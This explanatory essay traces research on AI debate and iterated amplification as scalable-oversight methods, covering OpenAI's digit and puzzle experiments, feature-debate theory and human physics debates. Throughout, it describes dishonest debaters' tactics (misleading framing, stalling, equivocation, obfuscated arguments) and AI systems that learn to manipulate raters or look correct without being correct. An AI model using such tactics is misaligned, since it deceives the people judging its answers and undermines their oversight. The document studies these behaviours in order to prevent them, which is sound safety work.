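# Waiting for Stronger Models or Building Toy Evidence: Research Strategy in AI Debate and Amplification, 2018 to 2026

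## What are debate and amplification, and why did they need stronger models?

Debate and iterated amplification are two proposed training methods that address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, a new model learns to match the resulting answers, and the cycle repeats. Nobody could properly test either method in 2018 because no model could yet sustain an argument in ordinary language. Researchers who believed in these ideas had to decide what to do without such a model.

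Suppose a layperson hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look, because that is all the layperson can judge. A confident, tidy, wrong answer earns as much as a right one and takes less work, so this can go badly even if the physicist isn't malicious. Machine learning systems trained on human ratings are rewarded in the same way. One OpenAI agent in a simulated three-dimensional world learned behaviour that was wrong but looked right in the flat video clip its human rater watched.

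How serious this is depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can't demonstrate others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, but can recognize when the task is done well. In a third group, the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a person to spot unaided. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network. For such tasks, people usually rely on a proxy they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that strongly optimizes the proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

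### The debate game

Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other side's loss. A model would learn the game by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. Because human time is expensive, a second model would learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most games. The debate produces the reward for training, and afterward the model only has to give its opening answer.

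The standard example is a debate over where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had forgotten. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end the game, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and then sure of the opposite after Alice mentioned the passport. Alice also cannot change her answer partway through. If she switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

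An ordinary conversation about the trip would cover beaches, seasons and air fares. The debate followed a single chain of points, and the scheme is attractive because of the claim that one such chain is evidence about everything left out. The full case for Bali is a tree containing every argument, every reply to it, and every reply to the reply, far too large for a judge to read. But Alice wanted to win, so if she had known of a better objection to Bali, she would have raised it instead of the passport. Her defeat on the passport is therefore evidence that Bali would also survive the objections she didn't raise. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, described debate to the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 as a search in which one debater has a tree of claims in mind and the other goes down it looking for a leaf with a flaw.

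The inference fails if the debaters are poor at finding objections. If Alice missed a decisive objection, the judge would learn nothing about Bali from her defeat. The inference also depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They called this an empirical question for any particular setting. The claim plainly holds in Go. A novice cannot tell a strong opening move from a weak one but can count the score at the end, so a finished game between two very strong players is evidence about the opening.

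A proof establishes which problems debate can settle with an idealised judge. It replaces the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle the problems in the complexity class P. If one debater may give H a piece of evidence x, H can settle the problems in NP, which have the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x passes H's check. If an opponent may reply with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where some x must pass the check for every possible y. Each further round adds another quantifier. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

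Counting primes shows how debate can reduce the judge's work. Suppose Alice claims to know the number of primes up to 2²⁰, which is about a million. She must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false, and her opponent, Bob, picks out a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After twenty splits, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done twenty additions and one primality test, whereas counting directly would have taken about a million primality tests.

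Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy. It assumes that H makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Human judges are fallible, and a real Bob may know that the total is wrong without being able to tell which half contains the error. OpenAI's own experiments later exposed this weakness in the form of obfuscated arguments.

### Amplification and factored cognition

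Amplification is based on delegation. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, describes a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. The person also has 100 assistants, each a copy of that person with their own fifteen minutes, whose answers arrive instantly. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the second level has 10,000. Factored cognition means solving a hard problem through many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by someone who does not know the big picture. It is unknown how much of human thinking can be divided this way, and Ought worked on the idea for years to find out.

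The holiday question is easy to split into smaller ones. Barnes divided it into which climates the traveller likes, what flights cost, and whether the passport is ready. One copy looks up fares, another the weather, another checks travel restrictions, and the person at the top combines the answers.

Since nobody has fast copies of themselves, amplification uses copies of a model instead. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call the human H, the current model X, and the human working with several copies of the model Amplify^H(X). H takes a question, asks X a sub-question, reads the reply, asks the next one, and after a fixed number of these answers the original question. X then learns to give that final answer directly through supervised learning. At first X answers at random, so it learns only what H can answer without help. H can then use those simple answers to handle slightly harder questions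 by splitting them, and X learns these too. As this repeats, X keeps learning from a system slightly more capable than itself. A further model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so that H doesn't have to take part in every round.

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates the procedure with long multiplication. It imagines a model that can add and that knows single-digit products and multiplication by ten. To find 384 × 19, the model splits the problem into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, then splits 300 × 19 into 300 × 10 and 300 × 9, and continues until it reaches products it knows. In general, the number of calls to the model can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. To avoid this, the model trains on its own answers at each level until it can give them in one step, a process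 called distillation, so that the next level up needs only one split.

Evans and colleagues named two ways the procedure can fail. First, humans may be unable to split every task into slightly easier ones; they called the assumption that humans can do this a strong one. Second, a single call to a neural network cannot in general reproduce what an exponentially large tree of calls would compute. They were somewhat optimistic about the second problem because AlphaZero's network does not play perfectly but still does very well against people.

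### How the two are related

Irving and colleagues thought of debate while trying to understand amplification better. In theory, both methods can solve the same class of problems, PSPACE. This class can be defined equivalently by games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or by recursions of polynomial depth, which correspond to amplification.

In practice, amplification and debate differ in who thinks of the questions. Amplification relies on a person, or a model that imitates a person, to find useful sub-questions. Debate leaves that to an opponent who may be far cleverer than any person and gains from finding the weak point. In the holiday example, if the judge can compare any two destinations, a two-step debate is enough, however many destinations there are. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament,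 with about ten rounds for a thousand destinations. On the other hand, in amplification a fresh copy of the model answers each sub-question and has no stake in the overall answer, whereas a debater always has a position to defend.

Debate is also easier to simulate with people. Barnes pointed out that an amplification tree with 30 nodes needs 30 people, because no one is allowed to see the whole tree, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

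### What a real test requires

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, listed what an informative test of debate would need. The debaters must know more than the judge, or the judge would not need them. The experimenters must know the right answer independently, or they cannot tell whether debate found it. The false answer must be plausible. The full argument must be too long for one debater to write out within the limit, or the opponent has nothing to do. The judge must be able to check something, since a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless. Human debaters must not give themselves away by their tone of voice or by pausing to invent a lie. These requirements are hard to meet together. Questions that have an agreed answer but still fool a layperson are hard to find, and a proper study needs many of them.

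In 2018 even the requirement that debaters know more than the judge was hard to meet, because AI systems were weaker than people at most things. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better reasoning. Later work uses the same method. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a common version in which the expert has read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not.

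Debate needed models that could argue fluently, and nothing could substitute for that ability. In its announcement of the debate paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI said it tested the method on images because of the state of language modelling. Nine months later, Irving and Askell wrote that real debates in natural language were still "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems". For amplification, OpenAI said in its announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), that tasks beyond human scale were out of reach for a prototype. Christiano and colleagues expected that realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model just to imitate the human's part. As of July 2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no published research on amplification that targeted natural-language tasks.

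Such a test needs strong debaters, because one path through the tree of possible arguments is evidence about the whole tree only if both sides argue well. If an honest chatbot had lost a debate in 2018, the experimenters could not have told whether lying beats honesty or the chatbot was just bad at arguing. A win would also have been ambiguous, since the dishonest chatbot might have been just as bad.

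In February 2019, the month Irving and Askell published, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. GPT-3, which could attempt many tasks after seeing a handful of examples, followed in May 2020. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, four and a half years after the debate paper. In 2021, Barnes described GPT-3 as a possible starting point for training debaters, so from about 2020 the lack of a usable model cannot fully explain what researchers did or didn't do.

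### Five options

In 2018, researchers could test these proposals with toy experiments, which used small artificial tasks that existing models could do. Irving and colleagues had programs argue over handwritten digits, and Christiano and colleagues trained models on puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The doubt about any such experiment is whether its result holds for strong models on real tasks. Christiano and colleagues conceded that their puzzles gave no evidence about whether humans can break down interesting real-world tasks.

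People could also stand in for the missing models. This tests the human judge directly, but people who play debaters may be inclined to tell the truth, and they get much less practice than a model gets in training. Researchers could also work on theory, which needed no models and had many open problems, including how to handle judges who err and debaters with limited computing power. A group could also build products, or do other work with existing models, in the hope that the skills and tools would carry over. The dated items on Ought's list of outputs begin with a May 2018 talk that set out the project, continue with accounts of its experiments in June 2019 and January 2020, and end with a library for writing language-model programs in September 2022.

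A researcher could instead wait and work on something else until models could argue. This saves the effort of running experiments that better models would make easy or pointless, but the researcher misses whatever they would have learned from those experiments.

In their published work, the inventors of debate chose not to wait for stronger models. Their 2018 list of future work included richer theory, more toy games, experiments with human judges, and natural-language debate "as soon as possible". Irving and Askell proposed all-human debates explicitly as an alternative to waiting for machine learning to catch up. People often apply the word "waiting" to these years in retrospect, and whether it fits has to be judged person by person. Good evidence would be a statement from the time that someone held off because the models were too weak, or work that stopped and then resumed when better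 models arrived. Much of the record is more ambiguous. Evans and colleagues described three amplification projects in detail in 2019, but added that they were not working on them and were interested in collaboration. By 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate and Christiano was leaving to start a research organisation, but neither change is enough by itself to show that they were waiting for stronger models.

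## What did the small machine-learning experiments of 2018 show?

OpenAI ran one machine-learning experiment for each method in 2018. In the debate experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by showing single pixels to a third program. In the amplification experiment, a neural network learned to solve puzzles without being given the solutions. Both experiments worked, but their tasks were very different from having people judge arguments in English.

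### The digit debate

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Both debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. Each debater names a digit, and then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has four pixels, or six in a second version. They can reveal only non-black pixels, which belong to the pen stroke. A debater can't misreport a pixel but can pick one that misleads. The judge then picks whichever of the two named digits it rates as more likely.

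The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained in advance to recognise digits from a few random non-black pixels. It got 59.4% right with six pixels and 48.2% with four, compared with about 10% for blind guessing. They then froze it, because training it alongside the debaters would have required the correct labels during the game, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them.

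The debaters chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and favours the moves that lead to good results. They did no learning. Each debater ran 10,000 trials per move and could use the judge network to see how each trial would end, which made it a strong player against that particular judge. The experimenters assigned one debater to argue for the true digit and the other to argue for a false one. If the honest debater can beat every false claim, a debater free to choose its answer would do best to choose the true one.

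Irving and colleagues describe a game in their announcement in which the image is a 5. Alice claims it is a 6, and Bob claims it is a 5. Alice reveals three pixels on the bottom curve, which would also fit a 6. Bob reveals three in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink. The judge sees six real pixels, three of them chosen to deceive it, and picks 5 because the image has ink that doesn't fit Alice's claim.

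Irving and colleagues scored the game under two sets of rules. In the stricter version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. They played nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any of the nine lies succeeded. In the looser version, the liar did not name a digit, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

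| Pixels shown | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to switch | Honest wins, liar commits at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest player | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's headline result is that, with six pixels, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. A large part of the gain came from making the liar commit to one answer. With four pixels, debate against an uncommitted liar added 11.5 percentage points to the random-pixel figure, and commitment added another 25.5. An honest player who moved first against an uncommitted liar won 51.0% of the time, hardly better than random pixels. The same rule stopped Alice from switching from Alaska to Hawaii in the holiday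 debate. Commitment makes lying harder because the liar has to make one particular false story fit, rather than just cause some confusion.

Most of the lies that worked were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the likely cause was the ban on showing black pixels, because the best way to refute an 8 is to show a black spot where an 8 would have ink. So some of the liar's wins probably came from that ban rather than from a general advantage to lying.

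Random pixels are a weak baseline, because in a debate half the pixels come from a player that has the correct answer and is trying to lead the judge to it. The gain shows that three helpful pixels outweigh three harmful ones, but not that having an opponent helped. Testing that would have required a condition in which a single adviser picks an answer, true or false, and then picks all the pixels to support it. The 2018 paper lacks this condition, which later debate experiments include under the name consultancy.

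### The amplification puzzles

Christiano and colleagues used five kinds of puzzle:

- Given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items, say where one item ends up after many shuffles.
- Work out the value of one variable in a chain of 64 assignments, where later variables depend on earlier ones.
- Add up a function over every input that matches a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where each star can be 0 or 1.
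- Find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links.
- In a collection of separate trees, find which tree a given point belongs to.

A hand-written program, rather than a person, played H, the human who splits the questions. Suppose the question is where item x ends up after 13 shuffles. H asks the model X where x is after six shuffles and gets the answer y. It then asks where y will be after six more and gets z. Finally, it looks up where one shuffle sends z. Only the lookup is sure to be correct, since the other two answers come from X, which can be wrong.

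All parts of the amplification cycle ran at the same time, and a second network, H′, learned to imitate H and answered most questions in its place. X was therefore learning from answers it had helped to produce, and nothing checked those answers against the true ones, so they could in principle have drifted into nonsense. To help X learn, the researchers began with puzzles of size 8 and made them harder whenever X matched at least 85% of its training answers.

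X learned all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues also trained directly on the true answers, with the same gradual increase in difficulty. Compared with this direct training, amplification needed modestly more training steps at worst, and about twice as much computation per question. It made between 6,000 calls to H, for the variable assignments, and 24,000, for the shortest paths, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. These figures count different things, since a call to H yields a way of splitting a question rather than its solution. The difference still matters if H is a person, because a team could plausibly do thousands of small tasks but not tens of millions of large ones.

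The result also bears on the doubt that Evans and colleagues raised a year later about distilling a huge tree of calls into one call. Distillation worked on these puzzles. A pattern with six stars covers 64 inputs, and X learned to give the sum without working through the tree of smaller sums.

Errors built up from level to level. X was always slightly less accurate than the combination of X and H′ that it was imitating. That combination was in turn slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on the easier ones below them, because getting a hard answer right required getting several easy answers right. The shuffling puzzles go only about five levels deep, so they are a mild test of whether such errors stay small.

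Christiano and colleagues argued that their main saving should carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a task with X's help is strictly easier than solving it without help. That may be true, but how much easier depends on the task. In these puzzles, the splitting rule fits in a few lines of code, but nobody knows a short rule for splitting a question such as which of two transit systems to build. Christiano and colleagues sketched a split of that question into usefulness, cost and risk, and then into smaller questions such as how to weigh costs now against costs later.

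### When does honesty win?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the digit game into a mathematical model, which they called feature debate. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel. The question asks for the value of some function f of those features. Two debaters who know every feature give answers a₁ and a₂, and then each reveals N features. The judge ends with a belief b, the average value of f over all the worlds that fit what it has seen. The first debater's score is

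u₁ = |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|,

so a debater gains when its own answer is close to the judge's final belief and its opponent's answer is far away. The second debater's score is the negative of this. The debate promotes truth if the best strategies lead only to correct answers.

This judge is close to ideal. It starts with the correct probability for each possible world and updates correctly, except that it treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them to persuade it. The MNIST judge had the same flaw because it was trained only on randomly chosen pixels.

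If f depends on at most N features, the honest debater wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If f depends on even one more feature, this guarantee can fail completely. The worst-case error is then 1, the largest possible, and for some questions the error averages one half over all possible worlds.

One kind of failure comes from what Kovařík and Carey call unfair questions. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether ten particular features are all 1, which they are. Each debater can reveal three features. The honest one reveals three of the ten, while the liar reveals three irrelevant ones. The judge still doesn't know the other seven and puts the chance that they are all 1 at 1 in 128, so it sides with the liar.

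Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether the number of 1s among the relevant features is odd, the judge stays at 50% until it has seen the last relevant feature. When neither debater can reveal all of these features alone, the best answer for both is one half, which is always wrong. If 1s are rare, the judge is confident throughout but changes sides every time another 1 appears. Irving and colleagues had already identified this swinging as a sign that a debate is not working, and said experimenters could measure it by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.

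A liar can also stall by raising objections that take the other side a turn to answer, like the passport problem in the holiday debate. Kovařík and Carey built questions with many such traps, in which one easy objection can take the honest side several turns to answer. If the judge loses patience before then, it goes with its surface impression.

The honest side does much better on some questions. When the pieces of evidence are independent, their effects on the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) add up. Each debater then uses its N turns to present its N strongest points, and the judge's error depends on how much stronger one side's unused evidence is than the other's. The honest side also does well when later features matter less and less. Suppose each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, the answer can vary by at most L, and each feature can account for at most half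 as much of that variation as the one before. The error is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, which is L/16 when each side has 16 turns.

Handwritten digits are probably closer to these easier cases. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a handful can be enough for the judge to identify the digit. That would explain why the honest debater usually won even though there wasn't time to reveal the whole image. The result may therefore depend a good deal on the choice of digits as the test.

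Kovařík and Carey also showed that if swapping the order of the debaters changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. In the four-pixel game, the honest player did 17.4 points better moving second when the liar didn't have to commit. The gap shrank to 2.9 points when the liar did have to commit. This check isn't clean here, since the player who moves last also has an easier search, but both it and the win rates suggest that commitment made the game more reliable.

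### What these tasks could not reveal

The prime-counting debate works because Alice has to make broad claims that Bob can challenge. Players in feature debate can't make such claims, which is why debate does so badly on the question about ten features. In ordinary language, the honest player could say that all ten features are 1 and challenge the liar to name an exception, which the liar couldn't do. Kovařík and Carey thought such claims were critical to the success of debate. The only such claim in the pixel game was the label each player committed to at the start, and that commitment made a large difference.

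Every pixel in the digit game was true, so lying meant selecting true facts to give a false impression. A debater could not invent a fact, use a word in two senses, or build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that the opponent cannot find. The game therefore tests only a narrow part of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A frozen network also doesn't reproduce the human weaknesses that worried Irving and colleagues most. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and they may fail to follow a debate even when each step is simple. People are also open to bribes and threats. Kovařík and Carey pointed out that a threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it. Debaters in the pixel game had no way to make threats.

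The experiment also could not show whether training leads to honest play, because its debaters searched for moves and were never trained. Irving and colleagues described one way training might fail. Once both debaters learn to be honest, they have no lies to expose and forget how to expose them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. The experiment's debaters could not fail this way because they recalculated every move from scratch and had no learned skill to forget.

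Amplification's largest assumption was that someone knows how to split the task. Christiano and colleagues gave reasons to expect that people could do this. The split doesn't have to be efficient, since X could still learn from ten copies of itself that together do only 10% better than one. Human organisations also outperform individuals despite office politics and competing ambitions, which copies of X don't have. These arguments are reasonable, but the puzzles did not test them.

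### Were the small experiments worth running?

The case for the small experiments is strongest for amplification. Nothing guaranteed that a network learning from its own assisted answers would converge. If it had failed even with a flawless splitter and puzzles that have exact answers, there would have been little reason to expect better results with people and messy questions. Getting it to work also revealed details that a written proposal could easily miss. X's helper copies ran on an average of its recent versions, because early runs suggested that this made training more stable. The mix of training questions had to include the sub-questions that H would ask. Reading the puzzle once and reusing the result for many questions made training about ten times faster.

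The digit game was more useful as a shared example than as evidence. Kovařík and Carey used it as the starting point for their model, and they report that Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier in 2019. OpenAI also built a version for people, in which two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel.

One objection to these experiments is that their designers picked tasks on which the methods ought to work. OpenAI acknowledged this for amplification, describing the idea as at a very early stage and the tests as limited to "simple toy algorithmic domains". Kovařík and Carey later found several ways debate could fail by using a theoretical model, without running any experiment, so the model was more useful than the digit game for finding failures. A neural network's ability to recognise a digit also gave no reason to think that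 people could judge debates, but OpenAI could test that with people straight away.

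## What did people standing in for models reveal, and why did OpenAI stop?

In February 2019, Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters "rather than waiting for ML to catch up to natural language debate". Their paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked social scientists for help because a debate without machine learning is a psychology experiment, and Irving and Askell had little experience outside machine learning. They compared the plan to the Wizard of Oz technique, in which designers test a computer system by having a person secretly do the computer's work, though in their version the substitution would not be secret.

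Irving and Askell mainly wanted to learn about the judge. They suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing abilities and biases. It could help a judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief to reach answers they would never have found alone, but a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed would reward the debater who confirms it. Debate would then work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether most people were above it. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateur forecasters who predicted world events better than many professionals.

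They also wanted tasks that resemble real uses of AI and, if possible, provoke a known bias. One of their ideas was to debate whether to call back a job applicant, using résumés that differ only in whether the name sounds white or African American. Most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter, even though nobody knows which applicants deserve a call. They warned that measuring judges requires practised debaters, so each new task could mean training debaters again first.

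### Early trials at OpenAI

The first trial was the cat-or-dog game. The debaters could talk, draw rectangles on the hidden photograph and lie about what was inside them. Each revealed one pixel at the end, and only that pixel had to be genuine. In one game, the honest player marked a long, floppy dog's ear. The liar marked part of the same ear and called it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest player replied that a cat's head would then have to be in a certain spot, where there was only brick. The liar said the cat was behind the bricks. The honest player answered that the bricks would then have an edge inside a certain rectangle, which was all one colour, and the liar resigned.

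The honest player won most of these informal games by forcing disagreements onto smaller and smaller parts of the photograph. Irving and Askell didn't trust the result, because a judge could easily spoil the game by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. An honest person can do this quickly, but a human liar hesitates while inventing details. An AI system might lie without hesitating, so honest wins of this kind would be weak evidence about debates between machines.

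They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. The first was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. (BPP is roughly what a computer can solve quickly if it may also toss coins.) The judge misunderstood the question and believed the dishonest expert. Because the judge said little during the debate, the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding or corrected it.

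In the second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a circuit's N inputs makes its output true. The honest expert said the time needed probably grows exponentially with N. The liar claimed to have a method that takes about N² steps. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and anything else they said could be false.

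After several tangents, the debate narrowed to one step of the liar's method. The honest expert quoted a sentence saying that the probabilities of all outcomes must always add up to 1. In quantum mechanics, a probability is the square of the size of a number called an amplitude. The liar's step took a little from one amplitude and added the same amount to another, which keeps the sum of the amplitudes fixed but not the sum of their squares. For example, the squares of 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1, but shifting 0.1 between them makes both amplitudes 0.7, and the squares then add up to 0.98. The liar answered that a measurement after each step would correct the total. The honest expert replied that the laws of physics also have to hold before the measurement.

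Every judge who read this transcript identified the liar. This was encouraging because few laypeople could have settled the question themselves, and the debate had reduced it to a contradiction they could more or less follow. But Irving and Askell asked readers not to treat this single debate as data. They mainly concluded that a debate's format matters a great deal. Irving still held this view three years later, when he told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that the judge's silence in the original design had been a mistake. He said judges need to ask questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood.

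### The physics debates of 2019

Irving hired Barnes to run debates between people at OpenAI. In the second half of 2019, she, Irving, Christiano and Long Ouyang were the main researchers on the Reflection-Humans team. Meanwhile, Ought was testing amplification with groups of people.

The team first planned a conventional experiment. Two debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines, which were accuracy before reading anything and accuracy after reading a single explanation that might argue for the correct answer or a wrong one. The second baseline is close to consultancy, the comparison the digit experiment lacked.

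The team abandoned the plan. Mechanical Turk workers, even those who passed a screening test, tried to finish as fast as possible. The researchers then used better judges who could talk to the debaters. Debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on one.

The team therefore set a much higher standard than beating a baseline. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and participants and experimenters should feel that the liar had been at a fundamental disadvantage. A high standard makes sense for a training method because, if honest debaters win 60% of debates between casual players, a model that practises for millions of games may find and perfect whatever won the other 40%. The new standard was also quicker to apply, since one well-chosen failure was enough to show that the rules needed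 changing. The researchers played most of the debates among themselves, looked for a lie that won, changed the rules to stop it, and played again.

This method is good at finding flaws, because researchers can see for themselves when a set of debate rules fails, but it produces little that an outsider can check. Without a statistical comparison, nobody can tell from these debates how much debate improves judges' accuracy. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had done, and described it as fiddling around with people who pretended to be models.

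The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. Judges found such questions confusing, while the debaters understood them well. The team had also tried debates about a text that the judge could see only in short quotations. It preferred physics because the judge had to deal with unfamiliar ideas as well as missing facts, as a judge of very capable AI systems would have to.

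Even good puzzles could fail as debate questions. The team tried one about the odd behaviour of a Slinky, the toy spring. Videos settled what the spring does, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation for it. They could only report what happened in the videos, which gave an opponent no argument to challenge. With other questions, someone preparing the dishonest case found the wording loose enough to make the supposedly wrong answer reasonable.

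### Why free conversation failed

Debate works only if the honest debater can show the judge the weak point in the other side's case. In free conversation, dishonest debaters kept preventing this. They ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or complained that they were badly posed and then asked their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and in many debates both sides ended up repeating the most persuasive part of their case.

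Liars also did well by speaking first and framing the problem misleadingly. They could then fill in that frame using only true statements. The honest debater had to attack a tidy explanation without having offered one, which was a weaker position than defending one.

The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Both debaters simultaneously state an answer and a few supporting claims, then each objects to the other's claims. The next round covers only one of the disputed claims. The debate keeps narrowing this way, which the team called recursion, and the judge decides only who won the last and smallest dispute. The prime-counting debate works the same way.

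The team let the debaters choose which claim to pursue, because the debaters know which accusation is true and the judge doesn't. Two physicists who each accuse the other of a mistake look the same to someone who doesn't understand the problem. Each time a debater chose, the team deducted a small part of that debater's score. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points several times, because exposing the mistake wins them all back. A liar facing a sound argument would keep losing points and find nothing. Without the deduction, the liar could drag the debate into side issues until it ended in a draw, and a method that mostly produces draws is useless for training.

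The judge was also told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Anything both debaters accepted therefore counted as true, and a debater caught in one lie lost. The assumption will often be false, but this doesn't change which strategy is best as long as an honest player beats every kind of liar. It could still cause trouble early in training, when both models might lie, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to become slightly more honest.

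### Holding a debater to one meaning

Narrowing a debate gave liars a new way to mislead the judge, because a short claim taken out of context can mean several things. Suppose a liar says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The liar argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first claim, the liar lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, the liar lists 5 and 7. Each list is defensible under some reading of "between", but the liar has counted 5 twice. A judge who sees only one of the lists can't notice this.

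The same trick was harder to spot in physics. In one debate, about an iceberg with a large air bubble floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that water would spill when the air escaped because the iceberg's displacement would increase. If "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, its displacement would increase, since the ice sits lower once the air is gone. But the ice only fills the underwater space the air has left, so no water spills. If "the iceberg" meant the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but that displacement doesn't change. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the challenge. The honest debater could see this but often couldn't explain it in 250 characters to someone new to the subject.

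Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can foresee every question an opponent will ask. She discussed the problem with Christiano. Chelsea Voss, who heard the idea through him, suggested asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later. The team called this cross-examination.

Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. In the iceberg debate, the opponent asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no record of whether the opponent later attacked the claim about displacement or the one about spilling, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it always answers "ice only", the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it always answers "ice and air", the opponent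 attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the opponent asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination also made debate more powerful in theory. With perfect play, it extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such a solution may be too long to write down, but a debater can claim to have one, and the opponent can question saved copies of the debater about any single detail of it. The copies don't know why the opponent is asking, so they can't tailor their answers to the argument. This holds the debater to one solution, as if it had been written down.

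People were a poor substitute for models under this rule. A model is easy to copy, so it could have followed the rule as designed, but with people the team had to imitate it. One version relied on good faith. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, both went back to the point where the ambiguous term first appeared and continued from there. In another version, each debater had a teammate who had read the debate only up to the original statement and answered in the debater's place, so debaters had to leave clear notes about what they meant.

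The team fixed several smaller problems in the same way. Judges began choosing the better of two answers instead of deciding whether a claim was true, because truth can depend on definitions. If every claim was true but together they gave a misleading impression, the debaters could argue about that impression as a separate question.

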